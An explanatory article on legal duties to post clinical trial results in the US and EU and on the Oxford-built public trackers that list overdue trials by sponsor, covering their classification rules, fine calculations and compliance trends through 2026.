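# Public trackers of unreported clinical trial results, and whether the method carries over to AI developers' disclosures

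## The duty to report trial results, and who was meant to check it (2007–2017)

A clinical trial tracker is a public website that checks whether the organisation behind each trial has posted its results by the required date. From 2018, researchers at the University of Oxford and allied campaigners ran two trackers, one for the United States and one for Europe, which name each organisation and count its overdue trials. Other outsiders have since begun listing what AI developers disclose about the safety of their systems, so the medical trackers have become a precedent of sorts. When the Oxford sites opened, the American duty to report was more than ten years old. Several public bodies could have checked who was complying, but none had published that information.

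A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers, often by comparing a group that receives it with a group that receives a placebo. The sponsor is the company, university, hospital or agency legally responsible for the trial and for reporting its results. A registry is a public database where sponsors list their trials and post what they found. The largest is ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000 and belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the biggest single funder of medical research in the United States. Results reporting means posting summary results on the registry, and an article in a medical journal does not count as a substitute. The summary results are tables showing how many people took part, how they did on the measures the researchers fixed in advance, and what harm they suffered.

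Journals give doctors a skewed sample of trial results. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication* that manufacturers and journal editors have been reluctant to publish data showing a product to be harmful or ineffective. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) summarises a 2014 systematic review, which found that only about half of registered trials reach a journal and that the odds of publication are 2.8 times higher for studies with statistically significant results. So a doctor could read every paper on a drug and still overrate it, because the disappointing trials are the most likely to be missing.

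The case that moved American lawmakers concerned Paxil, an antidepressant made by GlaxoSmithKline. Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general of New York, sued the company in 2004, alleging that it had concealed data showing that the drug caused suicidal thoughts in teenagers. The company disputed the charge, settled out of court and agreed to share far more of its data. In September 2015 the medical journal BMJ published a reanalysis of trial data the company had gathered in 2001. It found that Paxil worked no better than a placebo in teenagers and linked the drug to more suicide attempts. Charles Piller tells the story in an investigation for the news site STAT, which The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2017) reprints with annotations.

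### The American duty

Congress had required sponsors to register trials since 1997. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) added a duty to report results, but only for an "applicable clinical trial", and much of the later argument over who was breaking the law has been about which trials that phrase covers. According to NIH (2016), it covers studies in which researchers assign a drug, biological product or medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It excludes Phase 1 trials, the early ones that mostly test safety, and small feasibility studies of devices. The trial must also have a site in the United States, use a product manufactured there and exported for the trial, or have an FDA permit for investigational use.

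Results are due one year after the primary completion date, the day on which researchers examine or treat the last participant for the trial's main outcome. A sponsor can delay this by up to two more years by certifying that the product is still in development, or that its manufacturer is seeking approval for a new use. It can also request an extension for "good cause". Because of the law's definitions and these delays, many registered trials have no results due. Piller found that the drug company AbbVie had been involved in 459 registered trials, and that the law required results from 25 of them.

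The National Library of Medicine (2008), the part of NIH that operates the registry, expected a rule settling the details within three years, but it took eight. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of both NIH and the FDA, published a draft in November 2014, received more than 900 comments and released a 710-page Final Rule in September 2016, according to Proffitt (2016), in *Major Push for Clinical Trial Transparency from HHS, NIH*. The rule took effect on 18 January 2017. Until then the duty had covered only products that the FDA had approved or cleared. HHS's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) extended it to unapproved products, for trials completed on or after that date. It also required every trial to have exactly one responsible party, which is the sponsor unless the sponsor passes the role to the principal investigator.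 Results from the first trials under the new rule were due in January 2018.

FDAAA lets the FDA fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for all the violations covered by one proceeding. If the sponsor has not corrected them within 30 days of a formal notice, the FDA can add a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to Swann's FDA slide presentation, *ClinicalTrials.gov*. Inflation adjustments have since raised both maximums to $15,107, according to HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). At the original rate, a sponsor who ignored the notice for a year beyond the 30 days would owe up to $3.65 million for a single trial. NIH estimated that submitting a set of results takes about 40 hours.

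When HHS funds any part of a trial, it must also withhold the remaining money and any future grants from a grantee if it cannot verify that the results were reported. Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the grantee gets 30 days' notice to correct the omission.

### The European duty

Europe's rule was simpler but had weaker legal backing. A 2012 European Commission guideline told sponsors to post results for every trial on the EU Clinical Trials Register (EUCTR), going back to 2004, within 12 months of the trial's end. It exempted only phase 1 trials that were not part of an agreed plan for testing a medicine in children. The European Medicines Agency, which runs the register, was slow to build the software for posting results, so the final date for compliance slipped to 21 December 2016.

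Goldacre and colleagues point out that European compliance was easier to measure than American compliance because the guideline covered nearly all trials, and there was no need to work out which were exempt. But the guideline carried no formal sanctions, and a binding regulation took effect only in 2022.

### Who could have checked

In the United States, the FDA and NIH were both meant to check that trial results were reported. The FDA could fine violators. Swann says its staff assess possible breaches case by case, looking at registry records during inspections of trial sites and sponsors, following up complaints, and concentrating on riskier products and repeat offenders. NIH ran the registry and controlled the grants. According to UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, NIH had to publish any finding of non-compliance on the trial's record, and could keep a "Problems List"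 of delinquent parties and share it with the FDA.

In Europe, checking that results were reported fell mostly to national regulators, who receive the paperwork when a trial ends and are then supposed to chase the results. DeVito and Goldacre (2022) list 32 of these regulators in *Trends and variation in data quality and availability*. A sponsor applied separately in each country where it recruited patients, so a trial in six countries had six regulators, and each could assume that another was chasing the results.

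None of these bodies published a count of overdue results by sponsor. An American patient could check whether a single trial had results, but no official page showed a hospital's overall record. Nobody measured compliance in Europe until the Oxford group did in 2018.

### The first audits

Academics produced the first figures for the system as a whole. In *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012) searched the registry in January 2011 for trials completed during 2009, so that every trial had had at least a year to report. They started with 5,642 trials. They excluded phase 0 and phase 1 studies, trials that gave no phase, trials without an American site, and trials of something other than a drug, device or biological agent, which left 1,465. They then looked up each drug in the FDA's database of approved products,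 since only trials of approved products had to report at that time, and arrived at 738 trials that should have reported.

Sponsors had posted results for 163 of the 738 trials with a duty to report (22%), compared with 76 of the 727 without one (10%). Prayle and colleagues read the gap as a sign that the law was having some effect, but it is weak evidence for that, because trials of approved and unapproved drugs differ in other ways. The gap by funder was larger, with results posted for 40% of trials funded by industry alone and 9% of the rest.

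The FDA disputed the 22%. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the agency for an explanation, and Jeanne Ireland, an assistant commissioner, replied that the sample included trials completed before the law took effect and had not excluded exempt ones, such as uncontrolled trials. Hawkes (2012) reported the exchange in *FDA disagrees with BMJ study*. The objection about dates is hard to reconcile with a sample from 2009, though it could hold for some records, because Prayle and colleagues used the overall completion date when the primary one was missing. The objection about uncontrolled trials is fair, because their procedure did not remove them.

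Still, neither point plausibly explains the missing results for the other 78%. Among phase 4 trials, which study drugs already on the market, only 31.3% had reported. The Final Rule later settled much of the argument over controls by treating any interventional trial with at least one arm and a pre-specified outcome as controlled.

Anderson, Chiswell, Peterson and colleagues published a larger audit, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. They used an algorithm, built with input from the National Library of Medicine, to identify 13,327 trials that were "highly likely" to fall under the law and had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Of these, 13.4% had reported results by the deadline, and 38.3% had reported by September 2013, including those that reported late.

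The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* relayed on-time reporting rates of 17% for trials funded by industry, 8.1% for NIH and 5.7% for other government and academic funders. Anderson and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 45% of the industry trials had no obligation to report, against 6% of NIH's. The industry rate is therefore too low, and the true rate could be as high as about 31% if none of the exempt trials had reported.

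### Naming institutions

Neither audit named the universities or companies behind its figures. Piller told The Open Notebook he thought this was because academics who study reporting extend a professional courtesy to colleagues whose goodwill they may need for a job or a grant.

Piller's own investigation, which STAT published on 13 December 2015, named the institutions. His colleague Natalia Bronshtein wrote code to download about 200,000 registry records, and Piller spent weeks correcting misspelt names and grouping subsidiaries under their parent companies. They identified about 9,000 trials whose results had to be reported, then examined the 98 organisations that had been sponsor or collaborator on at least 20 of them. Counting collaborators went further than the law, which puts the duty on one party. The results went online as an interactive graphic in which readers could look up each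 institution.

Only two of the 98 organisations, Eli Lilly and AbbVie, had met the deadline more than half the time. Academic institutions reported results late or not at all for 90% of their trials, and companies for 74%. Stanford University had posted results for 26 of the 82 trials whose results were due, four of them on time. Six organisations, including Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and New York University, had missed the deadline on every trial. Piller calculated that the FDA could have collected $25 billion in fines from drug companies since 2008, but the agency had not imposed any.

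NIH also had a poor record. Its director, Francis Collins, said that NIH's own scientists were reporting about 90% of the time. STAT also found a rate of about 90% for studies due in 2012 if late results were included, but it put the scientists' on-time rate at 38% in the best year, 2013. Both figures can be right, and a sponsor defending its record will naturally cite the overall rate.

Some of those named responded quickly. Memorial Sloan Kettering had not posted the results of two trials of an experimental cancer drug in which 13 of 37 volunteers suffered serious adverse effects. It submitted them after STAT got in touch, more than two years late for one of the trials. This was one hospital's response to one journalist before publication, so it does not show how naming affects sponsors in general. The graphic also covered a single date and was not updated, so it would not have shown that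 a hospital had cleared its backlog the following spring.

By then AllTrials, an international campaign with patient groups among its supporters, was calling for disclosure. Two of its cofounders, the Oxford researchers Ben Goldacre and Carl Heneghan, later worked on the European tracker. AllTrials launched a tracker for American trials in February 2018, the Center for Biosimilars reported.

### What people expected to work

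Officials expected much of the improvement to come from clearer rules. According to the registry's page *Final Rule (42 CFR Part 11) Information*, the rule was meant to make clear which trials must report, when, and whether they had complied. Collins expected it to give the agencies "a firmer basis for taking enforcement actions", and NIH leaders predicted "rapid increases" in reporting, as Medical Xpress recalled in *Fewer than half of US clinical trials have complied with the law* (2020). In 2012, Prayle and colleagues had hoped that rates would rise as investigators became familiar with the law. That view fits what universities told STAT, mostly that staff were busy and had no money for the work. It fits the companies less well, since Eli Lilly employed seven people full time to post trial data and most of its competitors still missed most of their deadlines.

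Others thought that sponsors understood the rules but expected no consequences for ignoring them. Spitzer complained that nobody at NIH was "picking up the phone", though its grants gave it an easy way to apply pressure. Goldacre told STAT that draconian penalties might prove necessary. Three years later, he and his colleagues wrote about the European guideline and its lack of sanctions. They argued that public audit and a ranking of sponsors could achieve some of what penalties would, partly by embarrassing sponsors and partly by giving each university a list of the trials it had forgotten. Soon after the Final Rule took effect, Piller was asked whether the agencies would now enforce it, and he said it was too soon to tell. He thought both agencies were in limbo and that enforcement would depend on who was put in charge of them.

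## How a tracker turns registry records into a list of overdue trials

The FDAAA TrialsTracker went online on 19 February 2018, a month after the first results under the Final Rule fell due. The program downloads all of ClinicalTrials.gov, works out which trials should have reported results by now, and lists those that have not, grouped by sponsor. Goldacre devised it, and his Oxford colleagues Nicholas DeVito, a researcher, and Seb Bacon, a software engineer, did much of the work. In *FDAAA TrialsTracker*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2018) explain the program's rules and the reasons for each.

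The registry publishes an updated copy of its database every day. But no public field shows whether the law requires results from a given trial, and a tracker that guesses wrong can accuse a hospital of breaking a law that didn't apply to the trial.

### Which trials the law covers

In December 2017 DeVito asked the registry's support desk whether it knew which trials were applicable clinical trials. Staff replied that they label every trial internally as applicable, probably applicable or not applicable, and confirmed that outsiders could not determine this definitively from public data. They promised to pass on his request to publish the label, but warned that doing so might expose proprietary information in some cases. So the group had to reconstruct the label from public fields.

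For a trial that started on or after 18 January 2017, when the Final Rule took effect, the program checks that the trial is interventional, meaning that researchers assign the treatment. It also checks that the sponsor answered "yes" when asked whether the trial studies a drug or device that the FDA regulates. The program then removes the exempt phase 1 trials and device feasibility studies, but keeps combined phase 1/2 trials and those to which phases don't apply. It also removes trials that the sponsor withdrew before enrolling anyone.

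The law also requires a trial to have a link with the United States, such as an FDA permit for investigational use. The registry does not publish which trials have permits, so this condition looked impossible to check. DeVito had heard from colleagues that the missing field might be redundant, so he asked the registry's staff whether the registration form would accept a "yes" on FDA regulation from a trial with no American link. They sent him the error message that the form gives in that case. A "yes" is therefore enough to establish the link, and the program does not need the permit field.

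Trials that began before 18 January 2017 and ended later are harder to classify because their sponsors did not have to answer the question about FDA regulation. Officials call them "probable" applicable clinical trials. The program uses the sponsor's answer if there is one, a change that added 300 trials in March 2019. Otherwise, it looks for a relevant type of treatment and a listed American site. An older field on FDA regulation would have settled many of these cases, but the registry deleted it a week before the rule took effect. DeVito and colleagues recovered the field from an archived copy dated 5 January 2017 and used it to remove trials that sponsors had marked as unregulated, including some that seemed to them to require reporting.

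They settled most doubtful cases this way to limit false accusations, so the tracker probably undercounts overdue trials. The 2015 audit by Anderson and colleagues had included many industry trials with no duty to report. That did limited harm in a paper that named nobody, but it would have discredited a public list of offenders.

FDA spokesperson Lauren Smith Dyer told The Scientist that the agency had not fully reviewed the tool and would judge compliance case by case, because this "requires significant analysis of both public and non-public information". Jennifer Miller, a bioethicist at New York University who was not involved in the project, questioned whether a program could account for the rule's "complexities and ambiguities".

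The FDA's point holds for fines, where the agency needs proof in each case. It has less force against a list, since the permit field turned out to be unnecessary and a sponsor that spots an error can write to the tracker's makers. Some errors will remain, though. Bioequivalence trials, which test whether two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream in the same way, are only sometimes exempt, and no public field shows which ones are. DeVito and colleagues call the number of uncertain trials very small but give no figure.

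### Due dates, delays and results under review

The program calculates each deadline from the trial's primary completion date. Many sponsors enter only a month, although registry staff told DeVito that the exact day is compulsory. In those cases, the program uses the last day of the month. Sponsors must enter a predicted date when they register a trial, and some never replace it with the actual date. The law counts from the earlier of the two, so the program uses the predicted date for these trials, and a sponsor can't postpone its deadline by failing to update the record.

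The group, now the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, answers the usual complaints on the site's page *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. If a sponsor objects that the registry still lists its trial as recruiting, the group replies that only withdrawn trials are exempt from reporting and that the sponsor is responsible for keeping the dates accurate. If a sponsor objects that doctors are still following its patients, the group replies that the one-year deadline runs from the last visit for the main outcome, and that the sponsor can add later findings to the record when it has them.

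The public record shows that a trial's results deadline has been delayed, but not how long the delay lasts. It also doesn't show whether the sponsor has a certificate of delay or an extension for good cause. The tracker gives every delayed trial the full three years from primary completion, though some delays end early, for example 30 days after the FDA approves the product. If the FDA approves a drug soon after the first anniversary of primary completion, the sponsor could be more than a year late before the trial appears on the list.

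The program also waits 30 days after the deadline before it marks a trial as overdue, to allow time for registry staff to check the submitted results, which they can send back for correction. The Final Rule requires the registry to post results within 30 days even if this review is unfinished, but staff told DeVito in January 2018 that they had not yet put that into practice, and the review could take longer than 30 days. (The registry later announced that it would begin in January 2020.) Because the law requires sponsors to submit results by the deadline, the program checks the submission dates on a tab of each trial's page and counts a trial as reported while its results are in review. Otherwise, a university that met its deadline could be listed as overdue because the registry's review was slow. However, this means some trials counted as reported have results that doctors cannot read yet.

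Sponsors can also cancel a submission before the review ends. The program then puts the trial in a separate category, overdue with cancelled results, and counts the days overdue as if the sponsor had never submitted anything. Once full results appear, the program again uses the date of the first submission to judge whether the trial reported on time. A sponsor could therefore submit on time, cancel, resubmit two years later and still be listed as "reported", with no sign of the delay. DeVito and colleagues adopted this rule because there is little official documentation on cancelled results.

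The tracker classifies every other trial as ongoing, reported, reported late or overdue. It marks a trial "reported late" even if the sponsor submits results within the 30-day grace period.

### The fine counter

The tracker's home page, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, shows the total fines that the US government could have imposed and the total it has claimed. Six months after the tracker's launch, the potential fines had reached $500 million, according to the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker Milestones* (2018).

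An invented trial shows what goes into that total. Suppose researchers examine the last participant for the main outcome on 1 March 2024. Results are due on 1 March 2025, and the sponsor submits them on 29 June 2025, 120 days late. The law gives sponsors 30 days after a notice to correct the problem before daily fines start. The tracker assumes that the FDA notified the sponsor the day after the deadline, so it counts fines from 30 days after the deadline, which leaves 90 days. At $11,569 a day, the maximum when the site opened, the fines come to $1,041,210.

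The statute is stricter about when the 30 days start. Under its penalties section, which follows *Injunction proceedings* in the U.S. Code, they run from a formal notification, regardless of the deadline for results. If the FDA never sends a notification, there is no daily fine, even if the trial is ten years overdue.

In practice, under the FDA's *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* (2020), the agency generally sends a Pre-Notice first, which gives the sponsor 30 days. After that, it reviews the record again and, if the violation stands, issues the Notice of Noncompliance that starts the statutory 30 days. If the sponsor in the invented case received the Pre-Notice on 2 March 2025 and the formal notice on 1 April, the first day the procedure allows, daily fines could begin on 1 May. The sponsor would then face 59 days of fines.

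| Assumption | Days charged | Rate per day | Daily fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every late day counts | 120 | $10,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Tracker: notice the day after the deadline, then 30 days | 90 | $11,569 | $1,041,210 |
| FDA's 2020 procedure, at the fastest possible pace | 59 | $11,569 | $682,571 |
| The FDA sends no notice | 0 | none | $0 |

Even the figure in the third row is a maximum. The FDA has to file a complaint, the sponsor can ask for a hearing or settle, and the statute requires officials to weigh the sponsor's culpability, record and ability to pay.

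The tracker's total is roughly what the FDA could have charged if it had written to every late sponsor the day after the deadline and then collected the maximum. The makers leave out the initial fine of up to $10,000, since the FDA could deal with many trials in one proceeding, and they still use the 2018 daily rate although the legal maximum has since risen. Both choices lower the total, which is perhaps why the home page puts "at least" in front of it. That wording is fair as far as the rate goes, but it is hard to defend for trials whose sponsors never received a notice. The total is still useful as a rough gauge of how much enforcement the agency has passed up, but it isn't money that sponsors owe.

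### What a percentage hides

The site also ranks sponsors and gives the percentage of due trials each has reported. This percentage is informative for a large company, but for a sponsor with two due trials it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A sponsor with a higher percentage can also have more unreported trials. A university that has reported 180 of 200 due trials scores 90% with 20 unreported, while a clinic that has reported one of two scores 50% with one unreported.

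A reporting rate based on only a few trials is also a poor guide to what a sponsor will do next. If a sponsor has reported two out of two trials, and those two are treated as a sample of how reliably it reports, the exact 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from 16% to 100%. That range includes sponsors that fail to report most of their trials.

In real tables, too, the percentage of trials unreported can hide how many are missing. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, built a second tracker for the American registry that counts all interventional trials, whether or not the law covers them. In October 2020, Birkbeck and the University of York had the highest share of due trials unreported, 100%, but each had only one due trial. Imperial College London had the lowest share of the thirty,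 61.2%, which came to 137 unreported trials.

In the same study, the number of overdue trials depended heavily on the standard applied. Keestra and colleagues counted 1,468 due trials without results at the thirty universities under the World Health Organization's recommendation that every trial report within 12 months. The FDAAA TrialsTracker, which applies American law, listed four breaches for the same universities, including one trial that had reported late. Both counts can be correct, because few British university trials fall under that law. Keestra and colleagues thought four was an undercount because the tracker left out trials from 2007 to 2017, whose reporting duties were the subject of a federal court ruling in February 2020.

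A late submission still improves a sponsor's ranking. DeVito and colleagues intended this because they wanted a hospital that clears its backlog to see the benefit at once, which a journal article or STAT's one-off graphic could not offer. As a result, the ranking measures the overall reporting rate, and a sponsor that habitually reports two years late can still do well.

### How the European tracker differs

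The EU Trials Tracker followed in September 2018, and the two sites share much of their code. The legal rules were far simpler to program, because the only exemption to apply was the guideline's phase 1 exemption. The tracker also doesn't have to allow for certificates of delay or add up fines.

EUCTR has a separate entry for each country in which a trial takes place, so the program first merges the entries that share a trial number. It treats a trial as due only if every country's entry shows it as completed or terminated and at least one gives a date for the global end of the trial. It adds a year and four weeks to the latest such date. The four weeks cover the 15 working days that the regulator has to publish submitted results, plus five more for holidays. The program counts a trial as reported if its record has a link to results, whatever the linked file contains.

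The starting date also differs. The American year starts at the last visit for the main outcome, and the European year starts at the end of the whole trial. If doctors follow the patients for three years after that visit, the European deadline comes three years after the American one.

Many European records fail these tests. Goldacre and colleagues found 11,531 trials in January 2018 that every country had marked as finished, but 3,392 (29.4%) had no end date. Another 5,754 were marked as finished in some countries but not in others. A trial can end at different times in different countries, but 4,846 of these records also gave a date for the global end of the trial, which should exist only when the trial is over everywhere. A few dates were impossible, including a completion date in 2041.

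The site puts the trials it cannot judge into a separate category, "inconsistent data", and leaves them out of the reporting rates. A European trial with a neglected record therefore drops out of the count, whereas an American one usually still comes due on its predicted date. As a result, a university that never gets an end date onto the European register can look better than one that files its dates properly and then posts no results.

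The errors from these exclusions seem to nearly cancel across the whole register. In 2018, 49.5% of trials known to be due had results. Only 22.1% of the otherwise eligible trials with no end date had results, and counting them all would have lowered the rate to about 41%. But 63.3% of the trials with conflicting country entries had results, and counting those as well would have brought the rate back to about 49%. This is a rough check because some trials in both groups were probably not due.

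Errors in registry records may not cancel out for a single sponsor. Cochrane Belgium (2021) found Belgian trials falsely listed as ongoing and concluded that nobody could determine exactly how many results each sponsor was missing. It gave the Université libre de Bruxelles as an example and said that many other Belgian sponsors had the same problem.

The Bennett Institute says that problems with a trial's record can be the fault of the sponsor, the regulator or the design of EUCTR itself. The end date reaches the register through a national regulator, so a trial looks unfinished if the regulator fails to process the paperwork. The register also has no way to mark a trial that never started, so the sponsor has to file a statement in place of results, and the tracker counts that as reporting. British entries still marked as ongoing at the end of 2020 stopped being updated when the United Kingdom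 left the system, so those registered only there will never show an end date.

The tracker's makers do not correct registry errors by hand. In the slide presentation *The EU TrialsTracker*, DeVito tells sponsors that the site treats EUCTR's data as authoritative and that they must get errors fixed through the relevant national authority.

This policy keeps pressure on sponsors to get the official register corrected, since a correction on the Oxford site would leave the register wrong. It disadvantages sponsors whose regulators are slow.

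Sponsor names are the one exception, because EUCTR takes them as free text and the group has to merge the variants by hand, matching new ones every month. One company can appear as both GSK Ltd and GlaxoSmithKline Limited, and the Medical University of Vienna appears under its English and German names. The front page shows only sponsors with at least 50 trials on the register, so that tiny ones don't crowd the rankings, and readers can search for the rest. Cancer Research UK was outside the main table, although it had reported all three of its due trials when the site opened, according to ecancer's *Half of European clinical trials haven't reported results*. Because the cut-off counts registered trials rather than due ones, a sponsor in the table may still have only a few due trials.

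### Results that exist somewhere else

Sponsors of trials on the overdue list often reply that they published the results in a journal. In *Availability of results of clinical trials registered on EU Clinical Trials Register*, an audit in BMJ Medicine, DeVito, Morley and colleagues tested how often that is true. They took a random sample of 500 EUCTR trials that had ended before December 2018, which gave every sponsor at least two years to report. They looked for results on EUCTR, on two other registries and in journals.

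They found results on EUCTR for 53.2% of the trials. For another 117 trials (23.4%) they found results only elsewhere, and for the remaining 117 they found none. So about half of the trials without results on the register had results elsewhere. Goldacre and colleagues found a similar share in 2018, when they searched by hand for results from 100 unreported trials and found 46 in journals and five in other literature.

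A trial is "overdue" when its sponsor has failed to report results to the registry as required, though about half of the trials on the list have results available elsewhere. The trackers' makers say the law requires results on the registry for good reasons. Registry entries follow a fixed format, anyone can find them, and earlier studies found them more complete than journal articles, especially on harms. The audit partly supports this, since 55 of the 383 trials with any results had them only on EUCTR, where a doctor relying on journals would have missed them. But it found that the registry was only slightly faster than journals. Even after EUCTR's results database opened, the median time to results was 1,142 days there and 1,226 days in journals, while the guideline allowed 365.

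### Who keeps the trackers running

The trackers had no dedicated funding. Goldacre had a grant from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation for work on research integrity, and it also paid DeVito, Bacon and Francis Irving, the engineer who built the European site. DeVito and colleagues sought no separate funding. The code is open, so others could take it over, and the American site has a link for visitors to fund the work.

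Goldacre's original TrialsTracker stopped receiving support or updates in April 2017, according to the notice that RealKM's *Who's not sharing their trial results?* reproduces, and its figures have not changed since. The later trackers need regular upkeep because registries change. The American registry deleted a field and later added a section for results under review, and someone has to match each new sponsor name in the European registry by hand.

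Both trackers were still running in 2026. At launch the American site updated every working day, and the Bennett Institute's *TrialsTracker* still describes it that way. But the site showed data from 3 November 2026 and planned its next update for 10 November, which suggests a roughly weekly schedule. The European site's data dated from 2 May 2026, in line with its monthly cycle, and its text still included a note from January 2021 promising an adjustment for Brexit. The European tracker also covers a shrinking share of trials, because it includes only those on EUCTR. Newer European trials go on CTIS, which has its own legal deadline of 12 months, as Bruckner reports in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*.

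### What makes a duty trackable

A few people on a grant for something broader could check tens of thousands of trials because the duty itself has four convenient features.

The first is a list of cases made before anyone knows how they will turn out. Sponsors register a trial at the start, so the trial stays on record even if they never publish a disappointing result. Without registration, outsiders could count the published results but would not know how many were missing.

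There is also a fixed deadline, which a program can calculate from a date on the public record. When a European record lacks the trial's end date, nobody can establish that its results are overdue, even if the last patient finished long ago.

A program then checks whether the sponsor has submitted results to the registry. The original TrialsTracker also searched the medical literature for journal articles, and its makers accepted lower accuracy in order to cover so many trials. The registry check has a limitation too, because it doesn't assess the quality of the results.

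Finally, each trial has one responsible party, so readers can't blame a university for a partner's lapse, as they could with STAT's graphic. Europe also names a sponsor, but the sponsor shares the record-keeping with the national regulator in each country where the trial takes place. When a European record lacks an end date, the sponsor and the regulator can each blame the other, and the tracker can only list the trial under "inconsistent data".

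## The United States after 2018: sponsors named, no fines imposed

The tracker's makers downloaded all of ClinicalTrials.gov at least 15 times a month, so by late 2019 they could see how reporting had changed since the site opened. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020), published in the Lancet, gave the first full count of reporting under the Final Rule, using the registry as it stood on 16 September 2019.

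The rule did not cover 294,817 of the 316,342 trials. Another 16,650 were not yet due to report, and 666 had sponsors with a certificate of delay, which left 4,209. About four in five of these had begun before the rule took effect and ended afterward. Most were small, with a median of 57 participants.

As on the tracker, a trial with late results or results under review counted as reported. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and late for another 964, for an overall reporting rate of 63.8%. The other 1,523 trials had no results. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows.

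DeVito and colleagues also calculated the rates for the middle of each month from March 2018 to September 2019. The on-time rate had stopped changing by July 2018, and they concluded that compliance was poor and not improving.

The flat stretch covers most of the tracker's first 19 months. The rate changes slowly because it includes every trial due since January 2018, and trials reported late still count as having missed the deadline. But the number of due trials kept growing, so for the rate to stay level, sponsors must have handled the newly due trials about as badly as the earlier ones. Sponsors whose results fell due in the summer of 2019 could see the tracker for the whole year they had to prepare.

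That is fairly good evidence that naming alone did not make sponsors report on time. It is weaker evidence about the tracker as a whole, since nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. If a hospital found a forgotten trial on the list and posted the overdue results, that would have raised the overall reporting rate but not the on-time rate.

### Who reported on time

Companies submitted results on time for 50% of their trials, compared with 34% for universities, hospitals and other non-industry sponsors and 31% for US government bodies, according to the University of Oxford (2020). After adjusting for trial phase, location, sponsor size and other factors, DeVito and colleagues estimated that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that non-industry sponsors had. The gap in reporting at all was much smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Companies tended to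 submit just before the deadline, but their overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported. Perhaps universities miss deadlines mostly through disorganisation, while companies with compliance departments more often do so by choice, but the registry data can't settle this.

A sponsor's size mattered more than its type. DeVito and colleagues sorted the trials into quarters by how many trials the sponsor had registered. The on-time rate was 66% in the top quarter and 21% in the bottom. In *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, DeVito and Goldacre repeated the analysis with data from 18 January 2021 and found the same pattern. Sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials reported 19% of their trials on time, those with 12 to 220 reported 30%, those with 221 to 987 reported 47%, and the largest reported 66%.

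Trackers work through reputation, so they probably put less pressure on small sponsors, which miss the most deadlines. Stanford has to worry about a newspaper looking up its record, but a start-up with two trials probably doesn't.

Officials had hoped that clearer rules would raise the on-time reporting rate. Trials that began after the Final Rule took effect are a partial test, since it applied to them from the outset. In January 2021 the on-time rate was 37% for these trials and 41% for older ones. The newer group's rate may have been lower because it included more trials by small sponsors, but the figures give no sign that unclear rules had been keeping sponsors from reporting on time.

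### The rate from 2019 to 2024

DeVito and Goldacre found an on-time reporting rate of 39.5% in January 2021, slightly below the 2019 figure. By subtraction, 4,654 trials fell due between the two counts, and sponsors reported about 38% of them on time. Some of those deadlines fell during the pandemic. Companies' on-time rate fell from 50% to 45%, while other sponsors' rate stayed at about 34% or 35%.

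The overall reporting rate did rise. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has published two later figures from the tracker, one in Steinbrook (2023), in *Outrage of the Month*, and the other in *Update on Enforcing Reporting Requirements for Clinical Trials* (2024), in its drug newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills.

| Date | Trials due | On-time rate | Overall reporting rate | Trials without results | Source |
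|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% | 1,523 | DeVito and colleagues |
| January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% | 2,764 | DeVito and Goldacre |
| October 2023 | 19,429 | not given | 77.7% | 4,334 | Steinbrook |
| February 2024 | 20,855 | not given | 77.4% | 4,720 | Worst Pills, Best Pills |

Between the first row and the last, the overall rate rose by almost 14 points and the number of trials without results tripled. Both happened because the number of due trials grew fivefold.

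Steinbrook describes the 77.7% as trials that "complied with the reporting requirements". That is too generous, because the tracker's percentage includes results that arrived years late. If the on-time rate stayed near 40%, sponsors had broken the law on more than half of these trials.

Part of the rise would have happened even if no sponsor had changed its habits, because older trials have had longer to report late. As an invented example, suppose the same number of trials falls due every year, and half of them have results by the end of that year, 70% a year later and 80% from then on. The overall rate would be 50% after one year, 60% after two and 73% after six. In the actual count, no trial had been due for more than 20 months in September 2019, but some had been due for six years by February 2024. A fair comparison would use the share of trials due in each year that had results by a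 fixed time after the deadline, say 12 months.

In October 2024 the journal Nature reported that trial reporting was on the rise. MedPath's *Clinical Trial Reporting Rates on the Rise Globally, but Gaps Persist* gives Nature's American figure as 77.4%, which matches the tracker's figure for February 2024. If the figure came from the tracker, it was the latest available, because the tracker stopped updating that month and did not resume regular updates until March 2025, according to the Bennett Institute's *The FDAAA TrialsTracker is Back Online!* (2025). Its software had gone out of date, and there was no grant to pay for repairs. ClinicalTrials.gov had also moved to a new website, which broke the program that looked for results under review. For about a year, a hospital could clear its backlog without any change in its ranking, and newly overdue trials went unlisted.

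### The FDA's count in 2026

The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of studies "highly likely" to fall under the reporting duty had no results on the registry. That implies an overall reporting rate of 70.4%, seven percentage points below the tracker's 2024 figure. The two counts cover different trials, so the gap doesn't show that reporting got worse.

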